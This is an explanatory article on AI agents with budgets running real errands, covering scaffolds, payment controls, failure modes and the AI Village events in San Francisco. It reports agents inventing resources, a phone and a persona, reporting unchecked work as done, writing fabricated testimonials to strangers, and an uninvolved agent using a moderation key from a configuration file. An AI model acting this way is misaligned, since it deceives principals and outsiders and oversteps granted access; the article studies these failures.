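# AI agents with spending budgets and real-world errands: how they fail at logistics, delegation and follow-through

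## What an agent with a budget is, and what an errand asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly choosing actions through software tools and reading the results. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Since 2025, companies, researchers and private users have given agents money, or a person to spend it for them, and told them to organise events, stock shops, hire staff and buy things. These jobs are errands, meaning that each ends in a change in the physical world or an agreement with other people, such as a delivered order or a booked room. Unlike most of what people ask of a chatbot, an errand takes more than good text, since a caterer may fail to deliver the food even after an excellent e-mail.

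### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Everything else comes from the scaffold, or harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and rules about when it runs. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts this with a workflow, where programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model picks the next step, which suits errands because nobody knows beforehand how many venues will say no. However, the same guide warns that errors can compound.

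Willison's *How coding agents work* gives a small example. The scaffold starts the conversation with instructions, called the system prompt, that tell the model to write a line in a certain format with the name of a city to get the weather. The user asks about San Francisco, and the model writes the line. The scaffold finds the line in the model's output, runs the weather function, adds the result (61°, partly cloudy) to the conversation, and calls the model again so it can answer. An agent that orders sandwiches works the same way, except that the scaffold runs an ordering function.

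A weather lookup returns the answer to the question. When an agent e-mails a venue, it usually gets back only an acknowledgement that the mail system accepted the message, which doesn't show whether anyone at the venue has read it. Anthropic's guide recommends that agents get "ground truth" from the environment at each step. A coding agent can do this by running the code, but an agent on an errand often can't, because it would have to check in person at a physical place.

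OpenClaw, a free program that went viral in early 2026, shows how much of an agent is scaffold. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, it uses an existing model that the user picks, such as Claude or ChatGPT, rather than a new one. It lets the model run commands, handle files, install more software and keep notes on earlier work. The program stops to ask the user for passwords or payment details when it needs them.

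The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold stores the conversation and resends all of it each time. It can send only as much as fits in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An errand that runs for three weeks fills the window with web pages, old e-mails and tool results, and models recall details less accurately as the window fills, even before it is full.

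One remedy is compaction, which replaces older text in the context window with a shorter summary. In a demonstration in Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), an agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, and a summary of about 2,800 tokens then replaced everything before it. Of six details checked, the summary kept the three central facts and lost the three figures from appendix tables. The demonstration used obscure figures because they were likely to be lost, so it shows how compaction can drop details but not how often it does. But a request for ten vegetarian meals out of 50 is a similar kind of detail, and nobody notices it is missing until the food arrives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. The system it describes keeps a full log outside the window, so the agent can go back and look.

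The other remedy is a memory file, which holds notes that an agent writes for later sessions and reads back as fact. Anthropic's *Memory tool* comes with a standing instruction to check the notes before doing anything else and to assume that the context window may be lost at any moment. The agent relies heavily on the notes because a new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat quotes Anthropic saying. Suppose the agent has only written to a venue but notes "venue booked". In the next session, it will assume the venue is booked and have no reason to doubt the note unless it happens to reopen the mailbox.

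The scaffold also determines when the loop runs, so an agent may seem to forget a task when it just isn't running. If an agent sends an inquiry on Monday and its loop then ends, it won't read Tuesday's reply until a timer, an incoming message or a person restarts the loop.

### Four ways to have money

Some agents have no money but can search, write to people, and ask for donations or a free room. They can still do financial damage, because they don't need a card to make a commitment, meaning a step that binds someone to pay or perform. An e-mail that accepts a quote may be enough. So it helps to distinguish the means of payment from spending authority, which is what an agent may commit its principal to pay and whose approval it needs. As Willison points out, accountability stays with people, since software cannot take responsibility for what it does.

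In a second arrangement, a person buys what the agent requests. For example, the agent writes that it needs 50 sandwiches, and someone with a card orders them. This arrangement is the easiest to set up, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because a sensible buyer will quietly query a double order or fix a wrong address, and the agent then appears to have run the errand better than it did.

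When payments need approval, the agent arranges the purchase and the principal authorises the payment. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States in November 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan, uses this arrangement. The user registers a card once. Before each purchase, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network then issues a token, here a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the real card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has access to the real card details. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT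 Wallet for agent payments*.

The user's approval is a good check on the price but a weaker one on everything else, since a user may see the correct total on a phone screen and miss that the room is booked for the wrong Thursday. It also depends on the user reading the screen each time. Visa expects most agent purchases to begin with a person's approval, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period.

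The fourth arrangement gives the agent a card of its own. Mercury, a financial technology company, launched one in August 2026. A person creates the virtual card, and the agent then pays without anyone approving each transaction. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the customer sets the budget, the eligible merchants and the spending categories, Mercury's system declines anything outside them, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive said that customers had already been issuing ordinary virtual cards to their agents. A friend of Scientific American's writer planned a cruder version, giving his OpenClaw assistant a preloaded card with a $100 limit.

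A funded wallet works in much the same way. With PayBox, from the payments company MoonPay, the user deposits money and the agent spends it at merchants that accept agents, for instance to hold a restaurant reservation. Fortune (2026) compares it to carrying a purse. Some products combine these arrangements. Wirex's agent Navoka has its own bank account and debit card, but a payment outside the user's rules needs the user's approval, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*.

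All these descriptions come from product launches, so they cover how the controls should work but include little evidence of how well they work in use. Even a spending limit that works perfectly only caps the loss on the card. An agent can still send 50 lunches to the wrong address if the caterer is on the approved list and the price is within the budget.

### The steps of an errand

In a modest example, a principal asks an agent to arrange a room and food for 50 people on a Thursday evening three weeks away, with ten vegetarian meals and a total budget of $1,500.

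The agent first has to read the request. It can see the wording and which tools its scaffold provides, but it can't tell from these whether the request is missing details. For example, it may be unclear whether the $1,500 includes tax and service, or whether the guests need chairs. A short question to the principal would settle both points. If the agent guesses instead, every later step relies on that guess.

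Next, the agent finds options through web pages and search results, and it relies on these being current. A listed capacity of 60 may mean 60 people standing.

Then the agent agrees terms with the venue and the caterer. It can read the whole correspondence, or as much of it as compaction has left, but it trusts that the person who answers can speak for the business and has mentioned every charge. Suppose the room costs $600 and the food costs $16 a head, or $800 in all. The total of $1,400 fits the budget, but an 18 per cent service charge on the food adds $144 and brings it to $1,544, before any deposit. If the charge was in the caterer's second e-mail, the agent overspent because it misread the e-mail or got the arithmetic wrong. If the caterer never mentioned the charge, the agent could have found out only by asking.

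To pay, the agent uses one of the four arrangements and learns whether the charge was accepted or declined. It assumes that an accepted charge means an accepted order, which is risky because fraud systems may flag a legitimate agent purchase and cancel it. The payment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's competence. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that some websites block agents unintentionally, while others ban them on purpose. On the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that JPMorgan was blocking agents from shopping with cards its customers had given them.

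After paying, the agent asks the venue and the caterer to confirm the booking by stating the date, time, address and headcount. If it gets no reply, all may be well, or the inquiry may have gone to an address nobody reads. The agent then has to follow up two days later, which requires a scaffold that restarts it and a note that records the matter as open.

On the evening of the event, people take over. Somebody must unlock the door, take in the food and know which trays are vegetarian. The agent can send instructions and may get a "yes, fine" in reply, but it still has to trust that this person has read to the end, has the key and will turn up. The person also needs a contact who answers within minutes if the caterer is at the wrong entrance, so an agent that checks its mail once an hour is too slow.

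Last, the agent has to check the result. It cannot see the room, but it can ask for a photograph, a head count or a message from the host. Without these, it has no evidence that the dinner went as planned. Anthropic's guidance on memory files is that agents working on software should mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end. For a dinner, the closest equivalent is confirmation from a guest who ate there.

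The agent thus starts an errand working almost entirely from text and finishes it relying almost entirely on what other people tell it. Follow-through means carrying an errand past the first message by confirming, chasing, checking delivery and correcting errors, and most of it happens in the late steps.

### How errands go wrong

Six failure modes account for most of the trouble:

- An invented resource is a budget, phone, contact list or account that the agent treats as real though it does not exist.
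- Overspending covers payments and commitments beyond what the principal allowed, as well as purchases within the limit that make no sense at the price.
- A misread or lost instruction is one that the agent took wrongly at the start, or that dropped out of its context window or notes along the way.
- A false completion report is a statement that a step is done when the agent did not do it or did not check.
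- In a poor handover, the people who must act in the physical world lack the information, time or authority to do so.
- Outreach outruns logistics when the agent has invited guests, customers or job applicants before it has secured the room, stock or job they were promised.

One kind of failure can lead to another. If an agent records that a room is booked when nobody has booked it, the note is a false completion report, and it becomes an invented resource for every later session that reads it. The cause of a failure can lie in the model, in the scaffold or with the people involved, and the outcome alone rarely shows which. If the vegetarian meals never arrive, the model may have overlooked the request, compaction may have deleted it, or the caterer may have forgotten.

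### What kinds of evidence there are

Public trials, such as the AI Village, where agents organised events in San Francisco, show each step of real errands involving strangers, but there are few of them and spectators or staff may help. Shop deployments such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran shops in offices, show how weeks of trading with real customers affect an agent, though the companies that run them usually choose what to publish. Users' reports reveal failures that no researcher thought to test for, but not how common those failures are. Simulations let researchers run many models through the same conditions many times, but the simulated suppliers and customers behave only as the designers imagined. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time and so come closest to identifying a cause, though the tasks are short and the money is often pretend.

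Findings of every kind also go out of date quickly, because each applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added resets to the scaffold to prevent this. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, it no longer wrapped up early, and the resets were unnecessary.

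## Two public events organised by agents in San Francisco

The AI Village is a long-running trial in which AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, gives a group of agents a shared goal and lets anyone watch. Each agent has its own computer, an e-mail account and internet access, and they all share a group chat. Twice, the goal was to hold a public event in San Francisco, and Larissa Schiavo hosted both events. On 18 June 2025, four agents with no money got 23 people to come to a park to hear a story the agents had written. On 13 June 2026, newer agents had $1,000 and an event organiser to spend it for them, and 15 people came to their showcase in a rented hall.

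*Season 2 Recap*, by AI Digest's staff, describes the first event. Each event also has a goal page on AI Digest's site: *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) and *Organise an event!* (2026). Claude models wrote the summaries on these pages, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. The accounts of the 2025 event differ slightly. The goal page lists about 25 guests and two free pizzas, but the staff counted 23 guests, and both the recap and Schiavo's *Primary Hope* list three pizzas. The figures for the 2026 event come only from its goal page, so they deserve more caution.

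### 2025: looking for a venue without money

The four agents in 2025 were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within about a week, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 then replaced o4-mini. The staff let the agents choose their own goal, and the agents chose to write an interactive story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. They ran for two hours each weekday from 16 May to 18 June, or 48 hours in all.

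The agents' trouble with money began on 15 May, the day before the official goal started. They had found three rooms for hire at $460 to $920, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the page on their free week. When somebody asked about payment, o3 wrote that they could charge "the shared Agent Village credit card". Adam, a staff member, replied: "There is no agent village credit card, I think that's a hallucination." The agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales. Yet in the first hours of the official goal, according to the recap, o3 invented a budget and started a venue search based on it. Either the correction was no longer in its notes or it made up a new sum.

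Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, offers a general explanation in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. An agent that lacks a piece of information may fill the gap with a plausible detail and carry on as though it were true. In a venue search, the budget is an obvious gap. Most people who look for a venue have some money, so a model trained on human writing will probably plan more readily with a budget than without one.

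Because of the invented budget, the agents kept considering commercial venues. Sonnet negotiated with one by e-mail and learned that it cost $7,500. The goal page names the venue as the Melody SF and gives its quote as $7,500 to $15,500. According to the recap, the agents then turned to free venues. But o3 had already looked for free venues on the first day, when it went through the city's park and recreation halls, so the budget explains only part of the delay.

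Several free rooms required a permit or charitable status, or weren't available on the agents' dates. One 280-seat hall required an application 30 days ahead. When o3 learned this, the eventual date of the event was 33 days away, so an application that week might just have been in time. Oakland's public library had a suitable room, but the library closed at 5.30 on Saturdays and the agents planned to start at 7.

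The small number of inquiries probably mattered more than the imaginary money. In 26 days, with about 36 hours of running time, the agents sent only eight e-mails to venues. o3, whose main job was to secure the venue, sent one, Sonnet sent three and Opus 4 sent four. Agents in the same project could send more. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude models later attempted about 300 e-mails in two weeks. Most venue inquiries are refused or ignored, so an organiser who writes to eight places can easily end up with nothing.

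When the Oakland library didn't answer, Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to phone. None of the agents could speak or hear. Opus 4 recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet e-mailed the staff to ask for help, but o3 wrote that it had the calls covered. Anyone could write in the agents' chat at that time, and ten minutes after Sonnet's e-mail a viewer offered to ring the library. The viewer then noticed that the library took bookings online, so nobody needed to ring. The agents still spent time trying to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice and other calling services in case another venue failed to reply. Gemini was still trying to get into one of them after the agents had given up on venues.

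The invented phone did less damage than it could have because Sonnet asked for help despite o3's assurance. If Sonnet had believed o3, the agents would have waited for a call that no one could make.

Adam, one of the staff, finally ended the venue search by telling the agents to pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. This happened on 10 June according to the goal page, and somewhat earlier according to the recap. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. A human decision therefore made the event possible by removing the part of the job that the agents couldn't do.

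### The contact list that never existed

Sonnet made a sign-up form and began posting about the event on Twitter. At some point o3 also mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up, along with a Slack group of its own "alumni". The recap places this after the park was chosen, but the goal page shows the agents already discussing the list on 3 June.

o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", Resonance being the title of the story. This made matters worse, because an empty file with the right name looks like a list that has lost its contents. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover it.

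The agents' memory is a large part of why one remark occupied four of them for so long. According to the FAQ of AI Village, the project's newsletter, the scaffold prompts an agent to consolidate after every 40 actions, which means adding what it wants to keep to its memory file and starting a fresh session. When the file grows too long, the agent rewrites it in a shorter form. The FAQ describes the scaffold as it was in 2026, and some details may have been different a year earlier.

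With this arrangement, the agents can all come to accept an invention as fact in a few steps. o3 mentions the list in the chat, the others read it, and each agent notes in its memory file that the team has 93 contacts. In later sessions, the agents treat the note as fact, with nothing to show that it came from a single remark by o3. If an agent asks the others, they all confirm that the list exists because they have the same note. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch such errors within a session by checking their own action logs, but after enough summaries only the conclusion remains.

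Adam reached much the same diagnosis. On 13 June, when the agents believed they had lost responses to their sign-up form, he told them that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses and that they had all then recorded them. According to the recap, several people repeatedly told the agents that the contact list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. o3 even reported hashes for the missing files. Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist can't have one. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 later added some local media.

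The scaffold put corrections at a disadvantage. A viewer's message appears once in the chat and soon scrolls out of the context window, whereas the note about the list returns at the start of every session until the agent deletes it. A correction therefore works only if each of the four agents edits its own memory file. An agent that agrees with the correction but forgets to change its note will look for the list again the next day.

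Agents may also trust their notes over what people tell them. Kozobarich describes another incident in which Village agents searched for a document for a day and, when told it didn't exist, thought they were being gaslit. But the notes are sometimes right. *The Personalities of the AI Village* describes a spreadsheet from a later project that the agents couldn't find and the staff assumed was another hallucination. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich may be describing the same document, since the agents alleged gaslighting there too. An agent that accepted every human correction would have given up on a real file. A check at the source, such as a record of who created the list, when, and from which sign-ups, would have settled both cases.

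The staff put most of the blame on o3. In their experience it hallucinated far more than the other agents, which tended to take its statements at face value, and they suspected that the venue search would have gone better under one of the Claude models. Other incidents support their view of o3. According to AI Digest's project timeline, the agents had a free week a week after the event. *Holiday*, AI Digest's page for that week, reports that o3 claimed the team had tracked certain metrics since March and improved its speed by 18 per cent. When people pressed it, o3 admitted that the document existed only in its private drafts. But o3 wasn't the only agent to make things up. On the day it joined, o4-mini said the draft of the story ran to about 4,500 words, although it had never opened the draft. No one repeated the venue search with another model in charge, so the staff's suspicion remains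 a guess.

While the agents searched for the nonexistent list, they failed to use illustrations Gemini had made for the story, which were much better than those in the final slides. Gemini tried to send them through the chat as encoded text, but the chat cut the text off. It then e-mailed one image to the other agents, who ignored it. The rest stayed on its computer until the staff retrieved them after the event. The staff say they don't know why some information becomes part of the agents' shared memory and other information doesn't. One possible reason is that every agent could help look for a missing list, whereas the finished pictures only needed someone to use them.

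### Getting people to the park

The agents sent out a tweet promoting the event before they had a venue, a website or a sign-up form. Once they had made forms, o3 repeatedly posted links with part of the address missing, so anyone who clicked got an error page. The agents were typing the addresses from memory. An online form's address contains a long string of random characters, and one wrong or missing character breaks the link. After dozens of attempts, viewers taught the agents to copy and paste.

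That solution seems obvious to a person because people can't memorise such strings. A language model can write out a long address with no visible effort, and a wrong one looks as good as a right one. Opening the link after posting it would have revealed the error at once. o3 still had trouble with links after the event, when it took more than an hour to paste one into the chat. Sonnet did better, fixing the form when someone told it that the form didn't work.

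Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up. Opus 4 then checked the form responses and found eight. People had been signing up all along, but the agents had been searching for 93 contacts who didn't exist and hadn't opened the list of sign-ups.

The agents also needed a host at the event. The staff had promised a person to stream it but told the agents to find the host themselves. Opus 4 e-mailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Sonnet had asked on Twitter, where Schiavo saw the request on 17 June, the day before the event. That short public request brought in a capable volunteer within hours, after weeks of venue inquiries had failed.

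It is unclear how many of the 23 guests came because of the agents' publicity. One had flown in from Austin, Texas, but Schiavo writes that most of those present were people she already knew, including her fiancé, one of her bosses and others interested in AI safety. Some may have heard of the event from the agents, and some from her or from friends. Sonnet had more than 400 Twitter followers by then, but how many of them came is also unclear.

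### Taking instructions from agents

Schiavo was working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. She says she volunteered mainly out of curiosity. She also thought it useful to have examples of people responding earnestly to a harmless request from an AI.

Sonnet replied to Schiavo within 15 minutes. Its e-mail was clear and well organised, and gave a location in the park near the restrooms, an arrival time and an expected attendance of 20 to 25. It also described her role, which was to read the story aloud, take the audience's votes at three points in the plot and lead a short discussion. Sonnet also promised a comprehensive step-by-step guide, which she never received.

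When Schiavo didn't answer at once, the agents listed her in their notes as "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered sending an urgent follow-up. Then their two hours of running time ended. Schiavo wrote three times that afternoon to ask for a call, the guide and more information, and got no answer only because the scaffold's timetable had taken the agents offline. She didn't know this, so an organiser who had seemed anxious to reach her appeared to have suddenly gone silent. Sonnet could have avoided the confusion by telling her when it would next read its mail.

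The agents came back online at 6 pm on the day of the event, and at 6.08 Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a QR code that didn't work. She was due in the park at 6.30. She had already decided to go without confirmation, and she brought a laptop, earphones to use as a microphone for the stream, and a satellite internet connection because the park has very poor phone signal. No agent had asked for any of this. Schiavo writes that she takes it very seriously when she has told someone she will do something. A less committed volunteer might reasonably have stayed at home after a day without an answer, which would have left the agents without a host.

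During the reading, the audience voted at the first branch and the next slide made no sense. Schiavo described the problem in the agents' chat and asked them to find the fault. They fixed the slides within minutes while the audience waited, and she carried on. An agent could have found the fault before the event by following each branch to its end. Besides reading for the agents, Schiavo counted the votes aloud so that they could pick up the result from the stream.

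She found Sonnet a good teammate. o3 was bossy and kept offering services it couldn't perform, such as phoning her or going to the park to read the story itself. It once claimed to have a mobile phone and the name Olivia Zhao. False offers make a helper's job harder, because she has to work out which offers in her inbox are real with the event an hour away and no one to ask except the agents.

After the story, the agents wanted to thank Schiavo with food, and she asked for cheese pizza. They tried one delivery site after another but had no card to pay with. At that moment a man from a running group came over the hill and offered the audience his group's leftover cheese pizzas. People from the event later confirmed in the chat that the agents had nothing to do with it, though anyone who saw only the request and the pizza would have thought the agents had ordered it.

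### The follow-up picnic

The agents had decided to hold a second gathering on Sunday 29 June, so their feedback survey asked guests which flavour of cake they preferred. Schiavo offered to buy the cake and cutlery. She put up $100 for supplies, and Eleos offered $250. The agents only had to send her a shopping list by Friday evening.

On 25 June the agents still couldn't get a permit for Dolores Park. They lacked the password for the city's booking system, and the help desk hadn't answered their request for it in more than 24 hours. Adam had told them to hold the first event without a permit, and it's unclear why they wanted one now. They turned to planning a software project instead. The next day AI Digest gave them a new goal, a contest to run the most profitable merchandise store.

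It is unclear whether the picnic took place. The staff's recap mentions "an encore picnic" in a parenthesis, without giving attendance or identifying who brought the food. It refers to the store contest as under way and to mid-May as "last month", so the staff wrote it in the last days of June and may have been announcing the picnic rather than reporting it. If people did meet, Schiavo probably provided the cake, since the agents still had no money and could not do physical tasks.

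### 2026: a budget and a helper

For the second event, the staff gave the agents much of what they had lacked in the first. On 8 June 2026, a staff member called Shoshannah told four agents to organise an event at a venue in San Francisco and to be as ambitious as they liked. The four were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 joined them on the second day. Schiavo would work with them for a week, on call from nine to five, and spend up to $1,000 at their request. She had explicit permission to push back or suggest alternatives. As is usual when a person buys what agents ask for, her judgement became hard to tell apart from theirs.

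Schiavo offered the agents two venues, The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. The agents chose The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By the middle of the first afternoon they had a paid venue, a date and a sign-up page for guests. In 2025 the agents still had no venue after three weeks. Most of the difference came from Schiavo, who knew which halls to ask and could sign a contract, so the agents only had to choose between two options.

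They were much better at the work that came after. GPT-5.5 wrote food and logistics plans, volunteer templates and a run of show (a minute-by-minute schedule of the event). Opus 4.8 noticed that their materials put the venue on 29th Street instead of 26th, and caught the error before it reached the flyers. An agent can easily find a mistake like this, because both addresses are text and one can be shown to be wrong.

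Fable 5 tested the plans by role-playing Sam, a shy, non-technical guest who won't ask for help. It found that one activity station left such a guest with no way to continue, and that a schedule sign showed outdated times. The same day, the agents fixed these and the other problems it found. Later, Fable 5 caught two serious errors in the print files just before the deadline. In 2025 nobody had read through the story this way, and the audience found its dead end.

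Fable 5 also built two web tools for the evening. One, the Artifact Wall, was Schiavo's idea and let guests send short texts from their phones to a screen in the room. Guests sent 13, so at least part of the programme worked as planned without an agent having to speak.

Schiavo did much more than make the purchases. When the agents' many documents became hard to follow, she asked the agents to tidy up, and they reduced the documents to one authoritative plan. She talked them out of a rule against QR codes on printed material. She shopped at Costco and, when her printer broke, had the printing done at a FedEx shop. The day before the event, she went to The Fold and tested the slides, Wi-Fi, microphones, projector, QR codes and web tools. Fable 5 then declared the digital side ready based on her test, which only someone in the room could have done.

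### What went wrong on the night

The evening began with one agent missing because Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 after an export control directive from the US government. The missing agent had built the web tools and could no longer repair them, so the others divided up its duties. Any errand that depends on a single commercial model could lose access to it overnight.

The agents duplicated some work because of how they shared a chat. Schiavo asked for a one-page briefing for two friends who were helping her. Opus 4.8 wrote it within minutes, and Gemini announced that it had produced the same file. This happened several times that day. The agents avoided duplication when they said beforehand who would do what. In one case, Gemini took on clearing test entries from the Artifact Wall, GPT-5.5 prepared a backup, and Opus 4.8 handled faults in the web tools. The extra briefing cost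 nothing, but if two agents had each asked Schiavo to order the cake, the second order would have cost money.

The division of duties also had a weakness. Shortly before the doors opened, Opus 4.8 noticed that two entries on the wall were spam from outside promoters, but Gemini, which was responsible for removing them, had paused. Another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was following the conversation from a different chat room and removed them with a moderation key it found in a configuration file. This solved the problem, but an agent with no role in the event had used an access key on its own initiative.

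The live programme required the agents to speak on cue, through software that turned their chat messages into speech. Two days earlier, they had rehearsed a round in which four agents spoke in turn, and had finished it without mistakes in under two and a half minutes. On the night, Schiavo gave Opus 4.8 its first cue at 7.30, but it took 69 seconds to respond because it was consolidating its memory, and GPT-5.5 had to prompt it. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the text-to-speech command, and Schiavo had to call Kimi twice before it delivered its lines. In the rehearsed round, GPT-5.5 spoke before Opus 4.8 could introduce it, and Kimi fell silent again. Schiavo suggested improvising, and Opus 4.8 filled the gap with a joke.

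A minute's delay is very long in front of an audience, though it hardly matters when an agent writes to a caterer. The rehearsal couldn't reveal the problem because Opus 4.8 had started it when all four agents were ready. At the event, Schiavo gave the cue at a moment that suited the audience. The scaffold partly caused the delay, since it prompts agents to consolidate after a number of actions, regardless of what is happening around them. But the agents could also have consolidated before the show. Kimi itself later suggested never consolidating during a live slot. The goal page counts the welcome among the successes, as an example of excellent coordination in sequence, although its four lines needed a lot of prompting.

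In the evening's best-known moment, a guest named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. Gemini said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said it was cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 said it was a blank white rectangle. None of them expressed any doubt, though they should have realised from their disagreement that at least two of them were wrong.

One object on one camera is weak evidence about how well these models see. The picture may have been poor, and "blank white rectangle" suggests that Opus 4.8, at least, received little it could use. For errands, though, the models' confidence is the greater worry. If an agent checks a room by photograph and names whatever it sees with equal certainty, its principal can't tell when it is guessing.

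Opus 4.8 told the guests that the agents had made everything safe and paper-based partly because "we genuinely can't see the room". The plan fits that explanation, although an agent's account of its own behaviour isn't proof of the cause. In 2025, too, the agents learned the result of each vote because Schiavo read it out.

People made mistakes as well. The cake arrived with the inscription "AI Village Feild Day".

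More than 70 people had signed up and 15 came, or about one in five. The organisers had booked a hall for ten times that number. Guests can easily skip a free event, so some shortfall was predictable, and a message on the day asking them to confirm might have shown how large it would be. The goal page mentions no such message, although it leaves out much of what the agents did. AI Digest contributed substantially to the sign-ups by announcing the event in its newsletter, after which the count stood at 37. Sign-ups are easier for an agent to count than attendees because they arrive as text, and their number was rising for most of the week.

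### Who did the work

The division of labour in the two years was as follows.

| Step | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The agents, with a suggestion from Twitter | AI Digest's staff; the agents chose the kind of event |
| Finding a place | The agents searched without success; the staff told them to use a park; o3 picked it | Schiavo offered two venues; the agents picked one |
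| Contract and payment | None | Schiavo |
| Publicity | Sonnet on Twitter | AI Digest's newsletter; GPT-5.5 drafted an announcement |
| Sign-ups | The agents' forms; viewers helped them fix the links | A page on an invitation site |
| Programme | The agents wrote the story and slides | The agents wrote the schedule and demonstrations and built the web tools |
| Checking the material | Schiavo and the audience, during the reading | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, before printing |
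| Equipment and printing | Schiavo brought her own equipment | Schiavo had the material printed and tested the room |
| Food | A running group gave away its pizza | Schiavo did the shopping |
| Hosting | Schiavo, with a friend of the developers on the stream | Schiavo and two friends, with spoken lines from the agents |

In both years, people did nearly everything that involved a signature, a payment or a physical object. The clearest change was that the 2026 agents found errors in their own material before guests did, and they seem to have done so mostly without being asked. This is the best evidence from either event that the agents themselves had become better organisers.

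Even this is hard to attribute to the models, because the money, helper, venue and much else also changed between the two events. In 2026 the agents ran for up to eight hours a day instead of two, so they could answer Schiavo while she was at work. They ran for 36 hours over six days, compared with 48 hours over nearly five weeks for the first event, so there were fewer nights between sessions for them to forget things. AI Village had closed the public chat after August 2025, which removed both the viewers who had explained copy and paste and those who had sent the agents on pointless quests. It had also started requiring staff to approve messages to strangers.

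For example, the goal page reports no imaginary budget or credit card in 2026. The newer models may be less inclined to make one up, but they also had a real budget, so they didn't lack the money that o3 invented in 2025. Likewise, no agent needed to claim to have a telephone, because Schiavo had one. The fall from 23 guests to 15 doesn't show that the agents became worse at attracting people either, since a reading in a park among friends and a three-hour showcase in a hall are different kinds of event. A fairer test would give the 2026 agents the 2025 task, with no money and no organiser, and count how many venues they wrote to.

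The goal page gives no breakdown of the $1,000, so it is impossible to judge how well the agents used it. The sum also excludes the time of Schiavo, who was on call for five working days and then hosted the event on Saturday evening, for more hours in total than the 36 for which the agents ran. A week of an experienced organiser's time would probably cost more than the whole budget, and such an organiser can put on an event for 15 people with a week, $1,000 and no agents.

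## What agents write to strangers, and how people respond

Four agents with no money, room or telephone got 23 people to a park in San Francisco, but the host already knew most of those guests, so the turnout is weak evidence that agents persuade better than they organise. Charities and journalists who have never heard of the AI Village are a harder test. In autumn 2025 the Village's agents tried to reach many of them, and AI Digest's staff then reviewed the e-mails.

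### About 300 e-mails

Over two weeks, four Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements, according to AI Village's November review. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

The e-mails to charities came from a goal to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 had built a benefits screener, a website that shows people which public benefits they may qualify for. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a goal page with a summary by Sonnet 4.5, the agents first planned to advertise it on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, and a staff member warned that there might be no human helper to post for them, so they switched to e-mail. They contacted more than 50 organisations on the first day. When they had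 no useful answer by the next day, they sent follow-ups with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. A few charities had automatic replies promising an answer within five business days, but the goal had only two days left.

For their next goal, the agents built a daily puzzle modelled on the New York Times word game Connections and pitched it to journalists and podcast hosts. The e-mails were mostly accurate at first, but after five to ten of them, the agents began to make things up. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 was inaccurate from the start, telling the people behind a games channel that it had followed them "for years".

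An agent writing its tenth pitch probably works from the earlier ones in its context window or notes. If one of them exaggerates slightly, the next pitch starts from that exaggeration and may add to it.

Haiku wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. The claim may have come from a misleading statistic. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another machine-written summary, reports a click-through rate (the share of recipients who open a link) of 29 per cent from healthcare organisations for the campaign. Yet few people visited the game. Security software at large organisations often opens links to check them, so some of the clicks may not have come from people.

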